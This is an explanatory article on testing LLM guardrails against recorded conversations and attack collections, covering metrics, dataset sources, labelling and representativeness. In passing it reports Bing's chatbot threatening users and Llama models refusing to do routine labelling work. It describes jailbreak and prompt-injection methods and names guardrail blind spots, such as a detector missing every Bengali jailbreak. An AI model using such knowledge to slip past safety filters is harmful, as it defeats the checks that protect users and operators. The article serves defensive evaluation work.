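# Evaluating LLM guardrails on conversational datasets and recorded attacks

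## What is tested when a guardrail is run on recorded conversations?

A guardrail is a separate detector that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of a large language model, called the target model, and flags or blocks those that break a policy. Developers add guardrails because training the target model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for Google DeepMind's work on guardrails.

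Testers usually evaluate a guardrail by running it on stored interactions, some ordinary and some containing attacks, and comparing its verdicts with labels assigned beforehand. The record of one interaction is called a trace. It contains the messages from the user and the model, each of which is called a turn. If the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through software tools, the trace also contains the tool calls and their results.

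Jailbreaks and prompt injections both recur in these records. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its rules forbid. A prompt injection is text meant to replace the instructions a model should follow. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in a document, an email or a tool result. Papers don't always distinguish the two in the same way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) classifies attempts to override the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as jailbreaks, while *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test set for injection detectors, classifies them as prompt injections.

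### Where a guardrail sits

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a guardrail in *SoK*, their survey of jailbreak guardrails, as a function that takes a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the system replaces the model's reply with a stock refusal. The content can be the user's prompt, the finished reply, or the model's internal state while it computes.

Checking the prompt is faster because blocking it avoids generating a reply. Checking the reply means waiting for it, and Wang and colleagues measured longer delays when they ran the same detector on replies. But the detector can then assess how the model responded to the request.

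A guardrail can misjudge a reply if it reads it without the prompt. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies alone, and attackers got past it by having the model answer in disguised wording that made sense only next to the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with its prompt while the model is still writing. Human attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and the two systems guarded different versions of Claude.

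Agents add more points at which a guardrail can check a conversation. Microsoft lists four in its Foundry platform: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the tool's response, and the final output. Its separate Agent Control Specification lists eight, including "pre_tool_call" and "post_tool_call". *ToolSafe* (2026) writes the check on a proposed tool call as *y* = *f*(*a*, *H*, *u*, *T*), where *a* is the proposed action, *H* the history of earlier actions and results, *u* the user's original request, and *T* the tool's description, if available. The guardrail has to return the label *y* before the tool call runs.

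A filter for harmful text does not by default assess the effects of a command. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that when Llama Guard, Meta's widely used content filter, is given a command that erases a file system, its verdict depends on the words around the command and not on the fact that the command can't be undone.

What a test result means also depends on where the guardrail runs in the system. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. A tester who runs such a guardrail on every message of a multi-agent trace will count catches in messages that the guardrail would never check in deployment.

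### The main kinds in 2026

The smallest guardrails are text classifiers that assign each message a score. Examples include Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters, and ProtectAI's injection detector, which is built on the DeBERTa language encoder. They take little compute to run and are trained for a narrow purpose.

Fine-tuned guard models are language models trained further on labelled conversations to write out a verdict and usually a category of harm. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several, including Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its developers used more than 1.19 million samples to train the version that writes out verdicts. They also offer a version that scores a reply token by token (a token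 is a word or piece of a word) as the target model produces it.

A general language model can do the same work without special training. The operator writes a prompt that describes what to look for, appends the conversation, and reads the verdict from the answer. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer-support agent with a second model in front of it that is instructed only to detect requests for maths homework. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a judge as capable as the target model could double the cost.

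Probes require much less computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads the target model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway when it processes a text. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), drawing on earlier work, puts the saving at roughly six orders of magnitude compared with a separate language-model monitor. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals. A text log is not enough to test one, because the tester must run the recorded text through the target model again to recreate the activations.

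Deployed systems combine these kinds. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe decides the cases where its score is very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model decides the rest. Gemini runs on less than 10% of the inputs, and the cascade misses fewer attacks than Gemini does alone. Google has deployed misuse probes in the public version of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues also use a probe as the first stage, and combine a probe with a separate classifier in the second. Testing one component gives only a rough idea of how the whole system will behave.

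### One conversation through a test

In an invented example, a customer of an online bank asks its chat assistant what a card payment abroad costs. The assistant answers, and the customer then pastes a paragraph telling it to drop the bank's instructions and follow new ones. The bank stores these three turns in its log, and they form the record. A reviewer reads the record and marks the third turn as an attack, and this mark is the label.

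The guardrail receives the third turn without its label and returns a score *s* of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verdict is 1 (flag) if *s* > *τ*, the threshold, and 0 (pass) otherwise. The operator has set *τ* at 0.5, so the guardrail flags the turn, and the verdict agrees with the label.

Another customer pastes a newspaper paragraph about this very trick and asks whether her account is at risk. The reviewer labels the message harmless, but it shares much of its wording with the attack and scores 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5 the guardrail flags it, wrongly. Testers call such a message a hard benign input. Moving the threshold to 0.7 would put both verdicts right, and moving it to 0.9 would let the attack through. Every labelled item lands in one of four cells:

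| | Guardrail flags the item | Guardrail lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Label: attack or harmful | True positive (a catch) | False negative (a miss) |
| Label: harmless | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

Two rates follow, one from each row:

Detection rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

False-positive rate (FPR) = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

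If a test set has 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, and the guardrail flags 160 of the attacks and 30 of the harmless messages, its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 3%. The share of flags that are correct in live traffic also depends on the base rate, which is the share of traffic that is attacks. A tester needs labels as well as a count of flags to calculate these rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which is reassuringly low for users, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the flags were mistakes.

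The labels in a test set encode somebody's policy, so they are often less solid than they look. This is visible in Qwen3Guard, which has a middle verdict, "controversial", that the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The developers report F1, a figure from 0 to 100 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. On the prompts of one public test set, ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another, Aegis, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. Within each test set, the two modes use the same guardrail and texts and differ only in where they draw the line between safe and unsafe.

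The headline average of 90.0 for that version uses the better mode's score on each of seven English prompt sets. In either mode alone, the version averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives for a rival, PolyGuard. Choosing the mode separately for each test set is defensible if an operator knows which policy applies and can set the mode to match. The resulting average is less defensible as a prediction for someone who must choose one mode and keep it.

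Even a verdict that matches the label may depend little on the policy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave guardrails cases to check against written regulations, then deleted the governing rule, shuffled it or swapped it for another. Accuracy stayed the same for every guard model and probe they tried. Some of these guardrails never receive the rule, so changing it could not affect their verdicts. But one that did receive the rule, and cited the right clause over 90% of the time, barely changed its verdict when a permissive clause replaced it. These were regulatory cases, not jailbreaks, so the finding may not fully apply to recorded attacks, but it does mean that a high score on a policy test is weak evidence that the guardrail applied the policy.

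The same paper also found that results depend on whether the guardrail is given the text as a user's prompt or as a model's response. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, separated violations from compliant cases better when it judged the text as a response. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores as riskier than a randomly chosen compliant case, was 0.785 with the text as a prompt and 0.875 with the text as a response.

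### Flagging, complying and doing harm

A test on attacks can answer three separate questions. Does the guardrail flag the input? Does the target model comply with it? Does the whole system let harm through? Published figures often answer one while readers take them for another. Suppose four attacks arrive at a system whose guardrail checks inputs and blocks what it flags:

| Attack | Guardrail | Target model | Harm gets through? | Score for the guardrail |
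|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flags | Would have refused | No | Catch |
| B | Flags | Would have complied | No | Catch |
| C | Passes | Refuses | No | Miss |
| D | Passes | Complies | Yes | Miss |

Only one of the four attacks, D, caused harm, but the guardrail missed two. It also let C through, and the model refused C because of its own training. If the operator switched to a more compliant model, C would cause harm too, even with the same guardrail.

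Wang and colleagues report both counts, which can differ widely. Their attack success rate is the share of attacks that pass the guardrail and also draw a harmful reply, as judged by GPT-4o. Their pass-guardrail rate, for a guardrail on inputs, is the share of attacks it lets through, or one minus the detection rate. Perplexity Filter, which flags improbable-looking text, let through 95.8% of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over nine attack methods. The attack success rate was 23.9%, but it was 23.7% with no guardrail, so the filter did not reduce it. On a set of 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali, the first Prompt Guard missed every one, and the success rate was 4.4%, the same as with no guardrail.

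An output guardrail, which reads replies, is however right to let attack C pass, because the reply is a refusal and so is harmless. This is why the two rates coincide for the three guard models that Wang and colleagues set to judge replies (Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving its verdict). The pass rates of input and output guardrails therefore measure different things.

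How often attacks succeed against the whole system is the right measure for deciding whether a particular product is safe enough today, because the operator cares about harm. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for a guardrail that checks an agent's tool actions before they run. Attack success fell by 77.3% relative to no guardrail, while the agents' average performance on their tasks fell by 2.8 points. As a measure of the guardrail itself, though, attack success leaves out the harmless requests that the guardrail blocks, and Shire and Kim write that it "conflates detector behavior with downstream model compliance". They therefore count an attack as successful whenever the detector passes it, whatever the model does next, and accept that this does not measure how often a system is actually compromised.

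Recorded conversations are best suited to answering the first question. They can answer the second only for the model that generated the recorded replies, and answering the third requires running the complete system again.

### The BELLS framework of 2024

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes testing a model from testing a guardrail, which it calls an "input-output safeguard", and reports that guardrail testing had received little attention. Testing a model means supplying prompts and scoring its replies, while testing a guardrail means supplying whole traces and scoring its reports on them. The collections of jailbreak prompts that already existed were designed for testing models. A bare list of attacks contains no replies for an output guardrail to check and no harmless traffic from which to compute an FPR.

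They proposed three groups of tests. Established failure tests cover well-defined problems such as jailbreaks and forbidden content, and are used to compare available guardrails. Some of these tests would combine datasets made for content filters. Others would be converted from a benchmark made for models. The benchmark's prompts would be run through several models under varied instructions, some of which induce bad behaviour, and both the harmful and the safe traces would be kept.

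Emerging failure tests are small sets built from recent discoveries in research papers, user forums and lists of software vulnerabilities. They are meant to estimate how well a guardrail handles failures its developers did not know about. Dorn and colleagues suggested that independent parties keep some of these tests private so that the items could not leak into training data. They expected others to move into the established group over time. An attack's category therefore depends on the date and on what the guardrail's developers had already seen.

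Tests for new architectures cover systems for which no guardrail yet existed, mainly agents and groups of agents. Each test includes a minimal application, a set of normal traces, a set of deliberately provoked abnormal traces, and a simple baseline detector to show that detection is possible. The 2024 paper delivered a test only in this group, built from agents playing text-adventure games, and left the comparison of existing guardrails to future work. The claim that no detector could handle agent traces is now out of date, as *StepGuard* and *ToolSafe* show.

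Dorn and colleagues based the three groups on a view of the task as anomaly detection. An ordinary classifier learns from many examples of each class on a fixed list. They saw this as difficult here because harmful traces are rare compared with normal ones, and because nobody can list every harm in advance when new failures appear after deployment. Their examples include Bing's chat assistant threatening users and odd tokens that ChatGPT could not repeat and that triggered incoherent or insulting replies. A guardrail trained only on the failures known the year before would have had no examples of either.

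The argument is persuasive about the limits of fixed lists but less so about the remedy. Unusual traffic is often innocent, so a detector tuned to flag it may produce too many false alarms, especially when true attacks are rare. The first BELLS dataset did not reproduce that rarity, since half of its 200 traces came from agents instructed to behave unethically. Guard models still mostly use fixed lists; Qwen3Guard, for example, sorts harms into nine named categories. An emerging failure test can contain only failures that somebody has already noticed, so BELLS offers it as a proxy for performance on unknown ones.

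## Where do the conversations and recorded attacks come from, and how are they labelled?

Testers often build test sets from public collections instead of recording their own traffic. These collections come from chatbot logs, forums where people exchange jailbreaks, paid testers, games and competitions, and programs that generate attacks. A collection's origin determines who was attacking, what they wanted and which attempts the compilers kept, so it affects how to interpret a detection rate measured on it.

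### Logs from free chatbots

Three public datasets contain messages from real users. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains a sample of the opening messages that people sent to a free online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from the same demo and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models side by side. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from people who were given free access after agreeing to have their conversations published.

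| Log | Compiled by | Size | Dates | Share marked harmful | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Lin and colleagues | 10,166 opening prompts | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | 7.10% of prompts | Four researchers, after an automatic filter |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Zheng and colleagues | 1,000,000 conversations | April to August 2023 | 5.4% of conversations | OpenAI's moderation service |
| WildChat | Zhao and colleagues | 1,039,785 conversations | 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | 10.46% of user turns | Either of two classifiers |

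The percentages aren't comparable, because some are shares of prompts, some of conversations and some of single turns. A conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M counts as harmful if the moderation service flags any of its messages. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running that service on individual turns from both datasets. It flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

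Most of what the service flags is sexual content, which accounts for 88.5% of flagged user turns in WildChat and appears in 62% of flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A guardrail's detection rate on either log therefore depends mainly on how it treats sexual content, and is weak evidence of how it would treat a request for malware.

The users of LMSYS-Chat-1M aren't typical either. Zheng and colleagues write that most were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Ordinary traffic differs between logs. Coding and software dominate LMSYS-Chat-1M, while creative writing makes up 62% of a sample of opening prompts in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both logs, shows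 a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

All three logs come from plain chat services, so they lack most of what a company's assistant would handle, such as the operator's system prompt, retrieved documents and tool calls. People who know their conversations may be published also have a reason to keep serious wrongdoing out of them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that logs from ChatGPT or Bing would better reflect the wider public, but those logs are proprietary.

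A few heavy users can also dominate the attacks in a log. Zhao and colleagues counted how often seven well-known jailbreak prompts occur in WildChat and found 9,845 uses in total. The most common prompt accounts for 3,903 of these uses but came from only 211 IP addresses, an average of more than 18 uses per address. A guardrail that detected only the two most common of the seven prompts would catch 63% of the uses. IP addresses identify users only roughly, since some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

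The problem is larger in WildChat-4.8M, a later release that runs to July 2025. Before analysis, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 addresses and their 677,000 conversations, over 200 per address. The remaining 1.8 million addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each. The later months also contain huge spikes of activity that is mostly not conversation, which makes them less useful as a sample of ordinary chat, so the analysis stops at September 2024.

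### Forums, paid testers and games

Attack collections contain few ordinary messages or none. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text into one benchmark of 105,000 items, of which 47% count as malicious. Some of its attack datasets, in the sizes Fomin used, are:

| Dataset | Items used | Labelled malicious | Origin of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
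| Mosscap, with a small Gandalf set | 10,114 | 100% | Players trying to extract a password |
| LLMail-Inject | 9,998 | 100% | Contestants writing emails that carry injections |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 90.5% | Generated jailbreaks, such as role-play |
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95.3% | Instructions inserted into emails, code and tables |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 100% | Instructions inserted into tool results |
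| AdvBench | 520 | 100% | Harmful requests without disguise |

Forums supply jailbreaks that people wrote to use and share. Xinyue Shen and colleagues published a collection of these in 2023. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports that it contains 1,405 real jailbreak attempts and that Shen's group identified 131 communities behind them. People tend to post a jailbreak because it worked or because it is entertaining, so such collections over-represent long, reusable templates and leave out failed attempts and one-off rewordings.

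A jailbreak can also stay popular after it has stopped working well. "Do Anything Now", probably the best-known template, had the most users of the seven that Zhao and colleagues counted in WildChat, with 531 addresses. It also had the lowest success rate. A classifier flagged a reply in 16% of its uses, compared with 38% to 71% for the others.

Some dataset compilers select attacks for their strength. Zheng and colleagues built a small safety test from the top five jailbreak attempts against each of ten models. Success depended on the model attacked: when they ran these 50 conversations on several models, 74% succeeded against Alpaca, an early open model without safety training, and 16% against Llama-2-13B-chat. Success against a model is also not a direct measure of how well an attack evades a guardrail, because text that overcomes a model's training may be easy for a separate detector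 to spot. A detection rate on successful attacks alone could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on everything attackers try.

Paid testers can cover harms that volunteers seldom raise, because their employer decides what they should try. Anthropic's red-team transcripts and the multi-turn set MHJ both come from paid testers. However, a small group can write much of the text. Zheng and colleagues count 338,704 conversations from 143 people in a related collection, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. That is about 2,400 per person, compared with fewer than five per IP address in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Paid testers also attack because somebody asked them to, so their transcripts are poor evidence of what real attackers want or how often they try.

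Other benchmarks reuse this material. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a guardrail comparison from IBM Research, includes AttaQ, a set of harmful questions drawn partly from Anthropic's red-team data. Mariaccia and colleagues took nearly all their borderline prompts, and most of their benign ones, from the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Benchmarks with different names can therefore depend on prompts from the same small group of writers.

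Games produce far more attacks. According to Shire and Kim, players of the online game Tensor Trust wrote over 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. HackAPrompt was a large competition of a similar kind. In Gandalf and Mosscap, both from the security company Lakera, players try to make a model reveal a secret password. Mosscap has about 224,000 attempts across eight levels of difficulty.

Players of a password game try to get a model to reveal a secret that has no real value. They lose nothing by failing and can retry immediately, so one person may submit many small variations of the same idea. The resulting data contains many ways to persuade a model to ignore its instructions, but little or no harmful content. It also lacks attacks that target something valuable or that must be hidden in material a user would find normal. LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge with three levels of difficulty,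 is closer to real use because contestants had to put their instructions in the body of an email.

Whether a game message is an attack can depend on its context. Asking for a password is an attack when the model has been told to protect it, but an ordinary question when put to a help desk. In Fomin's benchmark, every Mosscap and Gandalf item follows a system prompt that contains the secret and forbids the model to reveal it. If a tester gives a guardrail only the player's message, the input lacks the context that makes the label correct.

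### Generated attacks

Programs can produce any number of attacks on any topic, most simply by inserting one text into another. BIPIA can place an instruction at the start, middle or end of an email, a piece of code or a table. Fomin used only the version with the instruction at the end, which doesn't test whether a guardrail detects injections elsewhere in the text.

Another method is to rewrite a short list of requests many times. Mariaccia and colleagues turned 330 plainly harmful prompts into 4,165 disguised ones, about 13 for each. Of these, 3,557 place the request in a story or role-play template, 548 change the text itself, for instance by encoding it, and 60 come from an attacker model that refines its wording over repeated queries. They weighted the average detection rate so that the templates would not dominate it. Each of the 60 model-written prompts counts about nine times as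 much as one template prompt, so a few of them can noticeably change the rate.

The same requests also recur across datasets that look separate. Zizzo and colleagues test on Harmful Behaviors, a list of about 500 requests, and on two sets of 520 attacks generated from that list by the automated methods GCG and AutoDAN. The three sets differ in the form of the attack but cover the same topics.

GCG searches for strings of characters that, when added to a request, make a model comply. Zizzo and colleagues generated their strings against Vicuna 13B, a model from 2023. These strings can still be used to test whether a guardrail detects that kind of text, but because they are fitted to Vicuna, they are weak evidence about the attacks that a search against a current model would produce.

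The logs have a similar bias, because 49% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, which had little safety training. Users who can get forbidden content by asking don't need to disguise the request, so the log probably contains fewer elaborate disguises than a log from a stricter model would. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts and generating new replies with other models. This works well for a single prompt, but in a longer conversation the user's next message responded to the old reply and may make no sense after the new one.

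Text generated by a program also repeats certain phrasing. A detector can learn to recognise that phrasing instead of the attack, which inflates its scores on similar data.

### Harmful content and adversarial form

A prompt can be harmful in what it asks for, adversarial in how it asks, or both. The following four prompts are invented:

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A request for help breaking into a colleague's email account | The same request, inside a story whose narrator obeys no rules |
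| **Harmless** | A question about how to choose a strong password | The same question, inside the same story |

A perfect content filter flags the top row, and a perfect jailbreak detector flags the right-hand column. If the labels mark harmful content, the jailbreak detector catches the disguised break-in request, misses the plain one, and raises a false alarm on the disguised password question. Its detection rate and FPR are both 50%, no better than chance, even though it classified the form of all four prompts correctly. The content filter gets the same scores if the labels mark adversarial form.

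If the test set contains only the disguised harmful prompt and the plain harmless one, both guardrails score 100% detection with no false alarms, so their scores are identical. Test sets that mix collected jailbreaks with ordinary chat come close to this. Separating the skills also requires the plain harmful prompt and the disguised harmless one, which is an example of a hard benign input.

Mariaccia and colleagues built their benchmark, the 2025 successor to BELLS, around this distinction, with a middle level for borderline content. LLM Guard, an open-source guardrail from ProtectAI, caught about 80% of the disguised harmful prompts but no more than 3.3% of the plain ones in any of the eleven harm categories. (The headings for these two rates appear to be swapped in the paper's overall table, as the breakdown by category shows.) A content filter can have the opposite gap. A classifier that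 Lin and colleagues trained on six older toxicity datasets combined found 37.2% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat but only 5.1% of the jailbreaks.

Mariaccia and colleagues defend testing jailbreak detectors on plain harmful requests by arguing that a filter in real use has to deal with a broad range of misuse, and that such tests push developers to state what their product covers. This is a good reason if an operator plans to rely on one guardrail alone, but a weaker one if the detector runs alongside a content filter meant to catch plain requests.

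People can disagree about whether a guardrail should flag a disguised harmless prompt. A bank may want to know that a customer is trying to get its assistant to ignore its rules, whatever the customer asks for next, while the operator of a storytelling app may not care. Mariaccia and colleagues measure how often guardrails flag such prompts but exclude the result from their main score because they consider the right answer ambiguous. As a result, flagging every disguised prompt does not lower a guardrail's main score.

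Other datasets merge the ideas of a jailbreak and a harmful prompt. ToxicChat treats a jailbreak as a special kind of toxic prompt, so it has no obvious label for a jailbreak with a harmless aim. It labels 1.75% of its prompts as jailbreaks. Zizzo and colleagues label Harmful Behaviors as "jailbreak", although its requests are not disguised.

### Labels from another policy

Two content filters can disagree without either being wrong, because operators forbid different things. Suppose a guardrail for an adult-fiction service follows a policy that allows sexual content, and never makes a mistake under that policy. A tester who scores it on the WildChat turns that OpenAI's service flagged will count every sexual turn it correctly allows as a miss. Since 88.5% of the flagged turns are sexual, its measured detection rate could be as low as 11.5%.

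Mariaccia and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the "expert advice" category of their test, which combines harm categories from sources such as OpenAI's usage policies and the EU's AI Act. They gave general language models a prompt that asks only whether a text is harmful or benign. GPT-4 detected every prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm but only 30% of the expert advice prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 100% and 20%, and DeepSeek V3 100% and 3.3%. The models can surely recognise a request for professional advice, so they probably missed these because the prompt didn't include the rule that such requests count as harmful. An operator who added that rule might see a very different detection rate.

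A mismatch can also show up as high precision (the share of flags that are correct) with low detection. Zizzo and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, which looks for categories of harmful content, on data where the positive items are many kinds of jailbreaks. Its precision was 97.2%, but it detected 17.1% of the jailbreaks. Some of those it missed contain no content that the service was built to find, while others do and should have been flagged. The detection rate doesn't separate the two, so a tester has to check a sample of the misses against the guardrail's own policy.

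### Labels for requests and labels for replies

A harmful request can receive a harmless reply, so each needs its own label. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation service flagged a user message in 831 conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, but flagged a reply in 53. For Vicuna-33B, the counts were 7,083 and 6,721. Zheng and colleagues call the flagged user messages jailbreak "attempts" and the flagged replies "successes", though some of the attempts are undisguised requests.

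If an output guardrail is scored against labels that describe only the request, every refusal it passes in the 778 unflagged Llama-2 conversations would count as a miss. When a harmless question draws an offensive reply, flagging that reply would count as a false alarm.

Reply labels also apply only to the model version that produced the replies, so a tester who combines replies from before and after an update is mixing two target models. In WildChat, the classifiers flagged chatbot turns more often than user turns in April and May 2023, but flagged user turns more often after June. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June.

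Lin and colleagues tested whether the reply helps to identify a toxic request. A classifier trained on the prompts in ToxicChat found 68.7% of the toxic ones and 83.5% of the jailbreaks. When they trained it on Vicuna's replies instead, still using the labels for the prompts, these figures fell to 58.7% and 54.4%. The second classifier could learn from its training data that a refusal suggests a toxic request. An ordinary output guardrail hasn't had this training, so it would do worse against the same labels.

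With agents the label may describe neither text, as when Dorn and colleagues labelled traces by the hidden instruction that the agent had received.

### Who assigns the labels, and how well they agree

The easiest way to label an item is by its origin. In Fomin's benchmark, six datasets count as entirely malicious and five as entirely benign, including 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus. This avoids having to read 100,000 items, but it gives the same label to an attack and to an idle remark by someone playing a password game. A guardrail that correctly allows such a remark is scored as missing an attack.

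People can judge each item separately, and their agreement gives an idea of how clear the policy is. For ToxicChat, four researchers first labelled the same 720 prompts. They agreed on 96.11% and marked 7.22% as toxic. The agreement sounds close to perfect, but most prompts are plainly harmless, and people who mark few items will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

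Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who each mark 7.22% of items at random would agree on 0.0722² + 0.9278² = 86.6% of them. If the reported 96.11% is agreement between pairs, kappa is about 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That would be respectable, but it would still leave real disagreement about which prompts are toxic, and detection rates are calculated from the toxic prompts.

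For the rest of ToxicChat, two annotators read each prompt that reached them, and the group discussed every conflict until it agreed. Discussion can correct careless errors, but the published labels don't show how many prompts were hard to judge.

Lin and colleagues used Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, to set aside 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts as harmless without having a person read them. In the trial, this filter had missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts, or about 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 11%. They then scored detectors only on the prompts that people had read. This avoids relying on the filter's labels, but it also removes the easiest harmless prompts, so the share of false alarms is likely to be higher on this subset than on the full traffic.

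Classifiers agree less well than these annotators. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify, an open-source tool, on WildChat. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of user turns, and both flagged 3.73%. Their raw agreement is 93%, but kappa is about 0.49. The researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. If every flagged turn was toxic, OpenAI's service found at most 58% of the toxic turns. A tester who used its flags as the correct answers would then count a better guardrail's detections of the rest as false positives.

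Every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M also comes with flags from OpenAI's moderation service. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* points out that applying one classifier to all the data allows a fair comparison between target models. But these flags are a poor basis for comparing guardrails, because the version of the service that produced them would score 100% by definition, and closely related classifiers would have an advantage.

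Selecting items by a detector's errors creates the opposite bias. Zheng and colleagues assembled 110 hand-labelled messages, mostly toxic ones that version 005 of OpenAI's service had missed. The next version scored 0.36 out of 1 on them, averaged over five categories, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. This set exaggerates the gap between the new version and GPT-4 because it consists mostly of messages the older version missed, though the new version may well be weaker than GPT-4.

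Labels from a general language model raise a similar problem. In the test by Mariaccia and colleagues, GPT-4 first sorted the prompts into benign, borderline and harmful, and two AI safety experts reviewed the results. Both experts had to agree on the borderline and harmful prompts. GPT-4 ranked first of the eleven systems in the main ranking, and Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that helping to label the prompts may have given it a slight advantage. They kept a separate set for evaluating GPT-4, which guards against leaked items but not against GPT-4 repeating its earlier judgements.

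Any advantage GPT-4 gets from having helped label the data is most likely on the benign prompts, where human checking was lighter. GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of them, compared with 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.2% for Grok 2, and part of that gap may come from prompts that another labeller would have called borderline. But DeepSeek V3 took no part in the labelling and flagged only 0.7%, so a model can have a low rate without that advantage. People could measure the effect by labelling a sample of the benign prompts without seeing GPT-4's labels.

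Safety training can also stop a model from labelling at all. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.00 on the 110 messages because it refused nearly every request to classify them. Mariaccia and colleagues left the Llama models out of their main comparison after the models gave no answer more than half the time. If someone compiling a test set used such a model to label it and dropped the items the model refused, the set would probably lose many of its most harmful examples.

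## What makes a test set represent real use?

Even a perfectly labeled test set can be a poor guide to how a guardrail will behave in a particular service. The false-positive rate depends on the service's ordinary traffic, because almost every message the guardrail could flag by mistake comes from it. The detection rate depends on the attacks the operator expects. A test set therefore needs to represent both populations, which a single pooled sample rarely does.

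A random sample of traffic contains the right ordinary messages but too few attacks. If 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, annotators have to read about 200,000 messages to find 200 attacks. Adding recorded attacks fixes the shortage, but the resulting mix doesn't resemble the traffic of any real service. This distorts figures that depend on both groups, such as the share of flags that are correct. The detection rate and the FPR aren't affected, because each is calculated from only attacks or only ordinary messages. In PIDS-Bench, injections make up 53% of the main test set. Shire and Kim calculate that if 1 message in 1,000 were an injection, only 7% of the flags from their strongest detector would be correct.

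An operator can draw ordinary messages at random from what users already send, but must choose attacks partly by predicting which ones will occur. Suppose the bank in the earlier example starts letting its assistant read documents that customers email. Its logs contain no indirect injections yet, but the test should include them because the new feature makes them possible.

### What has to match

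In both populations, the test items should match the service in:

- task and domain, such as questions about card fees and fraud for a bank
- language, including the local names and institutions that users mention
- length, of single messages and of whole conversations
- message format, such as typed text, an email, a table or the output of a tool
- the system prompt and tool descriptions, if the guardrail receives them in deployment

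A test set can differ from real use without harm if the guardrail handles both kinds of input equally well, but a tester can't assume that it does. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed badly when inputs became much longer. New designs handled the longer inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes. A test made of one-line questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a guardrail will work on a service whose users upload contracts.

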